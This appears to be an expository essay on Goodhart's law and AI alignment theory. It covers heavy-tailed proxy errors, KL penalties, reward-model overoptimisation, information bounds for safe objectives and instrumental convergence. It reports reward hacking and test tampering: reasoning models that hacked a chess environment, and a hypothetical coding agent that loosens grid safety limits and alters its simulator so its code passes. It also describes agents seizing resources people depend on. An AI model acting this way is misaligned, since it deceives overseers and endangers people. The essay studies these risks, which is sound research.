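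*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between score and true utility among options that score above a threshold. It calls Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, and strong if it becomes negative. When true utility and error are both normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero, though very slowly. If both have variance 1, it is 0.71 over all options and about 0.2 among those that score above 6. The correlation falls because the top options have similar scores, so the score does little to distinguish them, but their average true utility keeps rising with the threshold.

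### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *x* grows. To see what difference this makes, suppose half of all options are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = 0. We keep only the options that score above some threshold. The table gives the percentage of these that are good for three kinds of error. Normal errors have variance 1. Exponential errors exceed *x* with probability e^−*x*. Power-law errors are always at least 1 and exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

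| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To pass a threshold of 10, a good option needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10. If errors are normal, a good option is about 15,000 times as likely to pass, so almost everything that passes is good. If errors follow a power law, the probabilities are 1/729 and 1/1,000, so a good option is only 1.37 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, it is only 1.03 times as likely, so passing is almost no evidence that an option is good.

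El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, expected true utility rises to a plateau as selection on measured utility gets stronger. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to the average over all options, the same as with no selection. During the fall, measured and true utility are negatively correlated among the top options, which is what they call the strong form of Goodhart's law.

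The fall can begin early. In the power-law column, the best of the four thresholds is 2, which 56% of all options pass. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the score has a correlation of 0.99 with true utility, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

If the error is independent of true utility, selection never does worse on average than a random choice, because a higher V can only help an option pass. How bad an average result is depends on the options. An employer who gets an average applicant from a competent pool has only wasted some effort. If the options are arrangements of matter, as in Carlsmith's version, the average is close to worthless.

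True utility can have a heavy tail too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if true utility V and error X both follow power laws and V has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true utility among the top options approaches 1. Extreme scores then mostly come from options that are extremely good.

This requires selection strong enough to reach the tail and an assumption about the shape of the tail, where data is scarcest. It doesn't require a smooth utility function, since V takes only two values in the table.

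### Errors that depend on true utility

Suppose the power-law errors of bad options exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*² instead of 1/*x*³, while the error distribution for good options stays the same. Then 80% of the options that score above 2 are good, but only 12% of those above 10 and 1% of those above 100. Selecting for very high scores is much worse than choosing at random, because bad options produce most of the extreme errors.

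El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected true utility goes to minus infinity as selection gets stronger. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how much past content shifts a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, estimated and actual user satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest estimate has an actual satisfaction score of 986, while the best algorithm available scores 56,539. They don't present this as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that picking the algorithm with the highest estimate can be a very bad choice even when the overall correlation is good.

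Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors more systematically. If V and X are jointly normal with mean zero, expected true utility is the score multiplied by

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

With equal variances and no covariance, this gives the earlier factor of one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than X, which makes the factor positive whatever the covariance. True utility therefore grows without limit as selection gets stronger, even though its correlation with the score among the top options goes to zero, a combination they call benign.

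Without their assumption, the factor can be negative. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the factor is −1/4, so a score of 6 implies an expected true utility of −1.5. But then the score is negatively correlated with true utility over all options, and a small test would reveal this. With jointly normal errors, a proxy that helps under weak optimisation can't do harm under stronger optimisation.

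In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, true utility is never below zero, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true utility is small. As selection gets stronger, expected true utility falls towards zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the selection threshold divides expected true utility by about 4 if the error's density falls off like 1/*x*³, and by about 16 if it falls off like 1/*x*⁵. This is one constructed example, so it doesn't establish a general rule about lighter tails.

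They use "strong" only for cases where true utility goes to its minimum, as it does here. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had also used "strong" for the case where errors are independent and follow a power law, but true utility only returns to its average there, so the new definitions class it as weak.

Even when errors have light tails, their dependence on true utility can cap the gains from optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give an example in a footnote to *Catastrophic Goodhart*. True utility, V, is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every level of V. The paper states that expected true utility goes to 0 as the score threshold rises, but it actually goes to 1, so the gains are capped rather than eliminated. Very high scores nearly always come from options with V between −1 and 1, since large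 errors occur only there. Among those options, the ones with V close to 1 need the smallest error to pass, so they make up nearly all of those that pass a very high threshold. Expected true utility is about 0.57 for scores above 10 and about 0.96 for scores above 100.

We can make them disappear by moving the errors. Suppose the error has variance 4 only if V is between −2 and −1. Options that score above 2 have an average true utility of about 1.6, because most of them score well due to high true utility. Options that score above 4 have an average of about −1, because a score that high is more likely to come from a bad option with a large error. The error is still light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, but stronger optimisation first raises average true utility and then lowers it.

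### KL divergence

AI developers often try to limit the damage from errors by keeping a trained model close to the model it started as. They measure the distance with KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. If the starting model gives reply *x* with probability Q(*x*) and the trained model gives it with probability P(*x*), the divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*x*) log(P(*x*) / Q(*x*)).

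This is the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each reply, averaged over the trained model's replies. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Many papers use natural logarithms and nats instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the starting model gives a certain reply once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes the model give that reply every time, the divergence is about 10 bits. If training instead raises the rate to once in 100 attempts, and leaves the relative frequencies of all other replies unchanged, the divergence is about 0.02 bits. Making a rare reply ten times as common adds little divergence as long as the reply stays rare.

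In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train the language model to maximise

expected score − β × KL(P ‖ Q),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. They hope that the reward model is more accurate about replies like the ones it learned from. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(score / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Such a policy randomises, which a plain expected utility maximiser never has a positive reason to do, because the penalty isn't linear in probabilities.

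### Why the penalty can fail

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from that model as close to zero as you like. They call the resulting failure catastrophic Goodhart.

Suppose a score exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. If we raise that to one in 100 and scale the other probabilities down slightly, the average score rises by about 15, because scores above 1,000 average 1,500. The divergence from the original distribution is about 0.22 bits. If we instead raise the probability of scores above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the average score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0004 bits. Raising the threshold further gives the same gain with less and less divergence.

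With exponential scores, the same method raises the average by about 10 and produces a divergence of about 14 bits, however far into the tail we go. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any light-tailed distribution, a small divergence allows only a small rise in the average. This applies to true utility as well, so if V is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy score and almost no divergence while its true utility is no higher than the starting model's.

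The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the divergence will more likely both grow large, which could allow true utility to grow too. They are more worried about training with a cap on divergence, because once a model earns most of its score from rare, extreme errors, it can raise that score further by making the errors more extreme and letting its ordinary replies get worse.

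They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the scores have a continuous distribution, then relaxing the penalty raises expected true utility without limit.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores looked approximately normal in most of their tests, including the most realistic one, which used 16,000 replies from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were harder to interpret. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring example 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

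These are the tails of the whole score, so they are only indirect evidence about the tails of the error. Kwa and colleagues also think that in practice errors probably aren't independent of true utility, in which case their positive result doesn't apply. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap may create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to care about the largest gains and losses.

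### Quantilizers and stricter penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithms of the changes in probability, so a policy can make a few replies vastly more likely while barely increasing the divergence. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead limits the largest proportional increase in probability. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as large.

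If *q* is 1%, this factor is 100. Raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ multiplies it by 10¹³, so a quantilizer cannot adopt the policy that defeated the KL penalty. The guarantee does not ensure that the choice is good. In the power-law table, 89% of the options in the top 56% are good, compared with 58% of those in the top 0.12%. The designer has to choose *q* without knowing the tail of the error. The trusted distribution also has to be very safe, because the chance of a disaster could rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 each time the system acts.

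*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called a Rényi penalty. The order-2 version uses the logarithm of the average ratio of new to old probabilities, whereas KL divergence uses the average of the ratio's logarithm. In the example with scores above a million, the order-2 divergence is about 27 bits, while the KL divergence is 0.0004 bits. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the proxy score from growing without bound under many heavy-tailed distributions, though their conditions exclude power laws. Limiting the proxy score removes one route to catastrophic Goodhart but doesn't ensure that true utility improves.

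### A geometric account

Optimisation can also help at first and later do harm when there are no random errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, explains this with the geometry of policies. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, every policy is a point, and the attainable points form a convex shape with flat faces. Expected reward is linear in the frequencies, so for each reward function there is one direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

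Suppose a robot spends *x* hours a day on one chore and *y* on another, with at most 10 hours in total. The true reward is 2*x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* + 2*y*. The robot starts with both at zero and always adjusts its hours in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it adds two hours of the second chore for each hour of the first, and both rewards rise. It reaches the 10-hour limit at about *x* = 3.3 and *y* = 6.7, where the true reward is 13.3. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving time from the first chore to the second. By the time it spends all 10 hours on the second chore, the proxy has risen from 16.7 to 20 and the true reward has fallen to 10.

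The harm in this example comes from the limit on hours, not from an omitted attribute, since the proxy includes both chores and merely weights them wrongly. While the robot had spare time, changes that raised the proxy mostly raised the true reward too, but once it had none, every remaining change that raised one lowered the other. Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that stops training early. Here training should stop when the robot runs out of spare hours, but to know that in advance, a designer would need some idea of how far the true reward might differ from the proxy.

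### What experiments have measured

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known measurements in 2022. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and called its scores gold rewards. They then trained other reward models on its judgements and optimised policies against those. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and then declined, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

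Theory predicts that the gain grows at most with the square root of the divergence. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, a policy with a divergence of K nats can improve the average by at most σ√(2K), so doubling this limit takes four times the divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds a second limit, set by the amount of data. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M replies, and the best of *n* normal draws grows only with the square root of log *n*. The gain is therefore at most roughly σ√(2 log M), however much divergence the developer allows. Optimisation beyond that point mostly fits the proxy's errors.

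To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons (M). They then selected the reply with the highest proxy score from up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 97–99% of the variation when the judge's labels were noiseless and about 95–96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. Under either formula, the peak rises slowly with more data, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

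Aouad and colleagues didn't use human judges, and they selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a new policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to test the effect of heavy tails. They raised the size of each proxy reward to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign. With a power of 8, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. The replies keep their ranking, but the spacing between their rewards matters because a policy is a lottery over replies. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score generally kept rising. Higher-order Rényi penalties brought the two scores closer together.

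This supports the prediction that heavy tails can defeat a KL penalty, but only for tails that the experimenters created. Zhang and colleagues say that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, as Kwa and colleagues had found. The square-root law has also held up, but light tails have not prevented overoptimisation, at least without independence. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

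Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependent errors explain the difference, though they say Gao's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes an example of how dependence could arise, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Bad replies give more reason for an apology, so this error would favour them.

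### Whether to limit optimisation in general

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply the tail theorems to general-purpose AI. They argue that developers can't write down exactly what they want, and that training never fully satisfies the written objective. The gap between what developers want and what they get could grow in many directions, so we shouldn't expect it to have a thin tail. They call the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default" and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. As evidence that current systems exploit proxies, they cite experiments in which reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often hacked the game environment instead.

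Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions. They also claim that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which isn't true in general. In the table above, true utility can't exceed 1 and normal errors have no upper limit, yet selection keeps improving. Still, evidence of light tails wouldn't refute their conclusion, because dependent errors can cause harm without heavy tails.

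One proposed remedy is to stop training early or restrict a model's capacity. But if nobody can locate the point where further optimisation starts to reduce true utility, nobody can be sure that a given limit is below it, and a very cautious limit gives up real improvements. Developers can measure true utility on a sample as optimisation proceeds and stop when it falls. That works for gradual declines like the one Gao and colleagues found, but it is much less reliable if the harm comes from a reply that the model gives once in 100,000 attempts, since a sample of a few thousand will probably miss it.

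## How much information a safe objective must contain

A designer can make an objective more accurate by supplying more information about what she wants. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain. They argue that in complex environments the bound is too high for any designer to meet, so a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe.

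### The designer, the agent and the environment

In this model, a designer gives an agent an objective, the agent chooses a policy, and the policy leads to an outcome. For a company's coding agent, an outcome would be a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. The true reward scores each outcome between −1 and 1 by how much the designer likes it. She can't write the true reward down exactly, so she gives the agent a proxy reward instead.

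The environment is a table giving the probability of each outcome under each policy. The designer has to choose the proxy reward without knowing this table. The agent, which does know it, then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Both rewards depend only on outcomes, so Marklund and colleagues call them consequentialist. With such an objective, a designer can reward results that she doesn't know how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer. Their theorems don't cover objectives that depend on the actions themselves, such as imitating what people do.

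Mutual information is the measure of the designer's contribution here. It is the average number of bits you learn about the true reward by seeing the proxy. If the true reward is equally likely to be any of eight functions and the proxy identifies the right one, the mutual information is 3 bits, since three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight. If the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, the mutual information is zero. A message of fixed length must have at least as many bits as the mutual information between the true reward and any proxy built from the message. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so a designer must make at least 4 million such choices to convey 4 million bits.

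### Two baselines and a threshold

The *contemporary value* is the highest expected true reward that a policy can have if it uses no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot that runs on an untrained neural network has such a policy. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

An agent might know the environment perfectly but optimise a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained reward network might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. The *primordial value* is the highest expected true reward that anyone can get by having an agent optimise an uninformed reward function. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be near zero, and the contemporary value to be much higher.

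Performance is defined as catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold *T*, which can be anywhere from a baseline *B* up to the contemporary value. *B* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate a catastrophe with a coding agent at an energy company, whose proxy counts power outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a large blackout. The designer could fix this loophole once she knew about it, but they think there are too many possible loopholes to rule out in advance.

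If *T* equals the contemporary value, any expected loss, however small, counts as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, that a robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot, but this is hardly a catastrophe. They therefore measure the degree of catastrophe by how far performance falls from its value with no agent towards the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. In one example, these values are 7.8 and 0, so performance of 3.9 is half-catastrophic.

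### The bound

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Let *p* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 is that if the agent's expected true reward is at least *T*, then

I(true; proxy) ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*T* ‖ *B*),

where I is mutual information and KL(*T* ‖ *B*) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *T* and one that lands heads with probability *B*:

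KL(*T* ‖ *B*) = *T* log₂(*T*/*B*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *B*)).

The KL factor is larger when safe outcomes are harder to pick out. The attainability factor, 1/*p*, is roughly the number of safe outcomes the proxy must pick out, since most will turn out to be unattainable.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that they are independent of what the agent can attain.

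Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a simple world in which each outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable, and 60% of policies lead to safe outcomes. An agent that picks a policy at random reaches a safe outcome 60% of the time, while one that optimises an unrelated reward does so 0.1% of the time.

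In a thought experiment, the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. The environment picks one group, and only the outcomes in that group are attainable. The agent brings about whichever of them has the highest proxy reward. Since the designer fixed the proxy before the environment picked a group, the proxy already determines which outcome the agent would bring about in each group. The agent's chance of being safe is the fraction of these million outcomes that are safe.

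To select a safe outcome from one group with certainty takes about 10 bits, because one outcome in 1,000 is safe. To select one that is safe half the time takes at least

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits.

The groups' rewards are independent, so information about one group is useless for the others, and the bits needed for each group add up. The designer can't reduce the total by concentrating on some of the groups. If she used 10 bits for each of half the groups and none for the rest, the average would be 5 bits per group, which is above the minimum average of 4. A million groups therefore require at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

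This calculation uses the primordial value, 0.001, as the baseline term. The general theorem adds half the standard deviation, which raises *B* to about 0.017 here and lowers the KL factor to about 2 bits. With safe-or-unsafe rewards, *B* would be 0.001 in the general theorem only if about four outcomes in a million were safe.

### How large the bound is

The table gives the bound for a threshold of 0.5.

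| Baseline term *B* | Highest attainability *p* | KL factor | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | one in a million | 4 bits | half a megabyte |
| 0.001 | one in a billion | 4 bits | half a gigabyte |
| 10⁻³⁰ | one in a billion | 49 bits | 6 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power −16 trillion | one in a million | 8 trillion bits | a million terabytes |

Specifying a half-megabyte objective would take 4 million comparisons at one bit each, over ten times as many as Aouad and colleagues used in their largest experiment. Specifying it in text would take about 700,000 words, at roughly one bit per letter. Either would be a lot of work, but feasible.

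Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. With a threshold of 0.5, a KL factor of one terabyte requires a baseline term like the one in the last row, which has nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point.

The KL factor depends on what share of outcomes are safe, not on the length of a full description of one outcome, which may well be a terabyte. If 1 in 1,000 possible records of a company's year is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long the records are. Marklund and colleagues use this relationship to interpret the KL factor.

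Nearly every possible terabyte file is random noise, but this justifies that small a share of safe outcomes only if the agent starts with no idea that a working power grid is better than noise. Assuming identically distributed rewards has this effect, because no outcome then looks better than any other in advance. If the agent started with ordinary knowledge of what people like, someone could write a much better objective without further information from the designer, so the baseline would be higher.

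Language models get much of that knowledge from pretraining, when they learn from huge amounts of text. Discussion of a similar bound has raised the question of whether this helps. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes a proof that aligning an AI with "all human values" can require an intractable amount of communication, even if the AI has unlimited computing power. In one worst-case example, every state of the world needs its own objective.

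Defenders of that bound argue that pretraining doesn't avoid it. A short instruction works only if the model has already learned what the instruction refers to, so the bits from pretraining count too. That's correct, but the designer can get those bits from existing text instead of writing them. Thirty trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. Only some of this text is about what people want, and a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store at most 2 terabytes. Such a network has ample room for half a megabyte, but it couldn't meet a bound of a million terabytes.

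The attainability estimate of one in a billion is far too high if an outcome is an exact record of everything that happens. Suppose users make 1,000 unpredictable yes-or-no choices that the agent can't influence. Then no exact record has an attainability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the bound is this large only because we treat two records as separate outcomes, with independent rewards, even if they differ in just one irrelevant choice.

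### Independence and smoothness

If the reward is smooth, an agent that learns the designer likes one outcome can infer that she will like similar ones nearly as much. If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, learning that she is happy with a log gives the agent no reason to think she would be happy with the same log with one timestamp changed. An illustration in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* itself shows nearby outcomes with similar rewards, which independence rules out.

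A reward function can take far fewer bits to convey if it is smooth. In an example from the follow-up, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. Reward is high near one special square, low near another, and changes gradually with distance from them. An agent that knows this needs only the positions of the two special squares to work out the entire reward function. Each is one of 2,304 squares, so about 22 bits convey the true reward exactly. If each square instead had an independent reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, conveying all the rewards would take 2,304 bits.

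Theorem 2 relaxes the independence assumption. It assumes that the agent knows how outcomes are grouped into cells, that all outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and that different cells have independent rewards. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. The agent can attain a cell by attaining any outcome in it, so *p* may be much higher. For example, if the most attainable cell is "the grid ran normally all year" and the agent can attain it half the time, a KL factor of 4 bits gives a bound of only 8 bits.

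Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation like this is still unlikely to solve the problem. They consider a deterministic environment and assume that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so the agent can attain either every outcome in a cell or none. Each cell is then exactly as attainable as its members, so the bound doesn't fall.

That conclusion depends on the equal-attainability assumption. Suppose instead that each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. With 1,000 outcomes in each cell, the agent can attain an outcome in a given cell about one time in 1,000, and the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 4,000. With a million outcomes in each cell, it can do so about 63% of the time, and the bound is about 6 bits.

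I think independent attainability is closer to the truth for details that the agent doesn't control. If a user is going to send a message at 9:00:01, the agent can't attain a log in which the message arrives at 9:00:02, even though the designer values both logs equally. Equal attainability is more plausible for major features of the world. For example, if a city has no spare generator, every outcome in which the agent switches one on is unattainable. To calculate the bound for a real system, we'd need to know how finely people's preferences divide outcomes and how reliably the agent can reach each kind. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

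### An objective with no content

Theorem 1 also depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose the proxy gives every outcome a reward of zero, so it contains no information and rates every policy equally. If the agent broke the tie by following the first policy on a fixed list, its choice would be uninformed. When all uninformed policies are equally good, as in the simple world, the agent would get the contemporary value, so zero bits would be enough for safety.

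Marklund and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent breaks ties by outcome. The agent goes through a fixed list of probability distributions over outcomes and brings about the first one that is attainable and tied for best. An agent with an empty objective therefore pursues an arbitrary result with all its ability. The tie-breaking rule matters little for a learned reward model, which rarely gives two outcomes exactly the same score. It matters more for an objective that treats every outcome above some standard as equally good, because a designer could hope that the agent would then do something unremarkable.

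### Why enough information may not be enough

The theorem gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for safety. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two trains approaching a junction. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1 will lead a strong optimiser to cause the crash.

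In any finite world where people's values vary and no state is perfect, some proxy that is wrong about a single state is provably catastrophic. With a million independent rewards, such a proxy could contain nearly all the information about the true reward. If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of them and at least one other state, because no state can score above 1. These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

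Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world in which designers test how often the proxy differs noticeably from the true value. They find that catastrophic proxies can pass the test however strict it is. A limit on how steep both functions can be would change this, because a proxy badly wrong at one point would also have to be wrong nearby.

How much that helps depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose each state consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and that shifting all of them by up to 0.1 changes either function by at most 0.2. If the proxy is wrong by 0.8 at some point away from the edges, it must be wrong by at least 0.4 throughout a surrounding cube with sides of length 0.2. If each state were a single number, this region would cover a fifth of all states and random testing would soon find it, but with ten numbers it covers only about one ten-millionth of them.

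### Limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. It applies to an agent that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for departing from it. A number λ, the optimisation pressure, sets the proxy's weight relative to the penalty. For any positive limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within the limit and a positive λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true value.

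In the proof, the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. Optimising slightly for the proxy shifts the agent towards policies with above-average proxy scores. The noise is as likely to favour bad policies as good ones, but the scaled-down copy always favours good ones, so expected true reward rises.

Stronger pressure can undo the gain. Suppose there are a million policies that nobody can tell apart in advance. Half have a true value of 0.6 and half 0.4, except for one disastrous policy with a true value of 0. The proxy gives 1 to the better half, 0 to the worse half and, by mistake, 20 to the disastrous policy.

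| Pressure λ | Chance of disaster | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | one in a million | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2% | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.002 |

The theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny, though Marklund and colleagues describe it as showing that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes". If the faint copy has 1% of the true reward's strength and the policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, a pressure of 0.1 raises the expected true value by only about 0.00001. The theorem also gives the designer no way to find the right λ.

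### Objectives that can change

Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. They also acknowledge that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

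They see more promise in an agent that keeps learning what the designer wants. It could learn from the feedback she gives as she watches it act, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from its surroundings. In the follow-up, they argue that the existing world contains information about human preferences, because people have spent a long time improving it and their preferences evolved in it. People want oxygen, for example, and the air already contains it. Theorem 1 excludes most of this information by assuming that rewards are independent of what is attainable and that the proxy never changes.

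In the world with a million groups, the designer needed 4 million bits because she had to prepare for every group in advance. If she can wait until the environment has picked one, she needs only about 4 bits to make the agent safe half the time, or about 10 to identify a safe outcome for certain. Marklund and colleagues don't prove a theorem about this case. Waiting would require the agent to consult her before doing anything irreversible, to describe its options accurately, and to let her change its objective.

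## Whether most goals make power worth seeking

Some things would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. An agent can't make paperclips or prove theorems if it has been destroyed, and energy, money and computing power help with both. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would therefore have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that some means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of situations and final goals (the things it wants for their own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Many later writers group these means together as "power".

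Bostrom's "therefore" is open to question, since an agent could choose not to pursue power even if power would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents would pursue it. He adds that the usual argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

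### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gave the first formal version of Omohundro's argument. Its model universe is divided into separate regions, and an action in one does not directly change the others. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. Only resources connect the regions. An action in one region may need resources and may produce more, which the agent can then use in any region. The agent can also leave resources idle, so having more never makes it worse off.

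Suppose people live in one region and the agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens there. The agent has what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch" in that region if it can get back all the resources it uses there and some extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the extra resources would let the agent do strictly better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region where people live.

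An agent that cares a little about that region may still take its resources. Suppose the agent's utility from what happens in the region can vary by at most 5. If the best it can do elsewhere is 100 without the region's resources and 110 with them, it will take them, because the gain of 10 exceeds the largest possible loss. If its utility for the region could vary by 20, the theorem wouldn't apply.

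In a toy version, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it doesn't care about the region where people live, and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit there except possibly one. If it does value 1s there, it burns some bits and sets the rest to 1, again except possibly one. In both cases, people who wanted some other pattern of bits don't get it.

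Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect a powerful AI to trade with us or ignore us. In the model, the agent trades only if trading gets it more resources than taking them would. It ignores a region only if the resources there aren't worth extracting. They find this implausible for Earth, where each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day.

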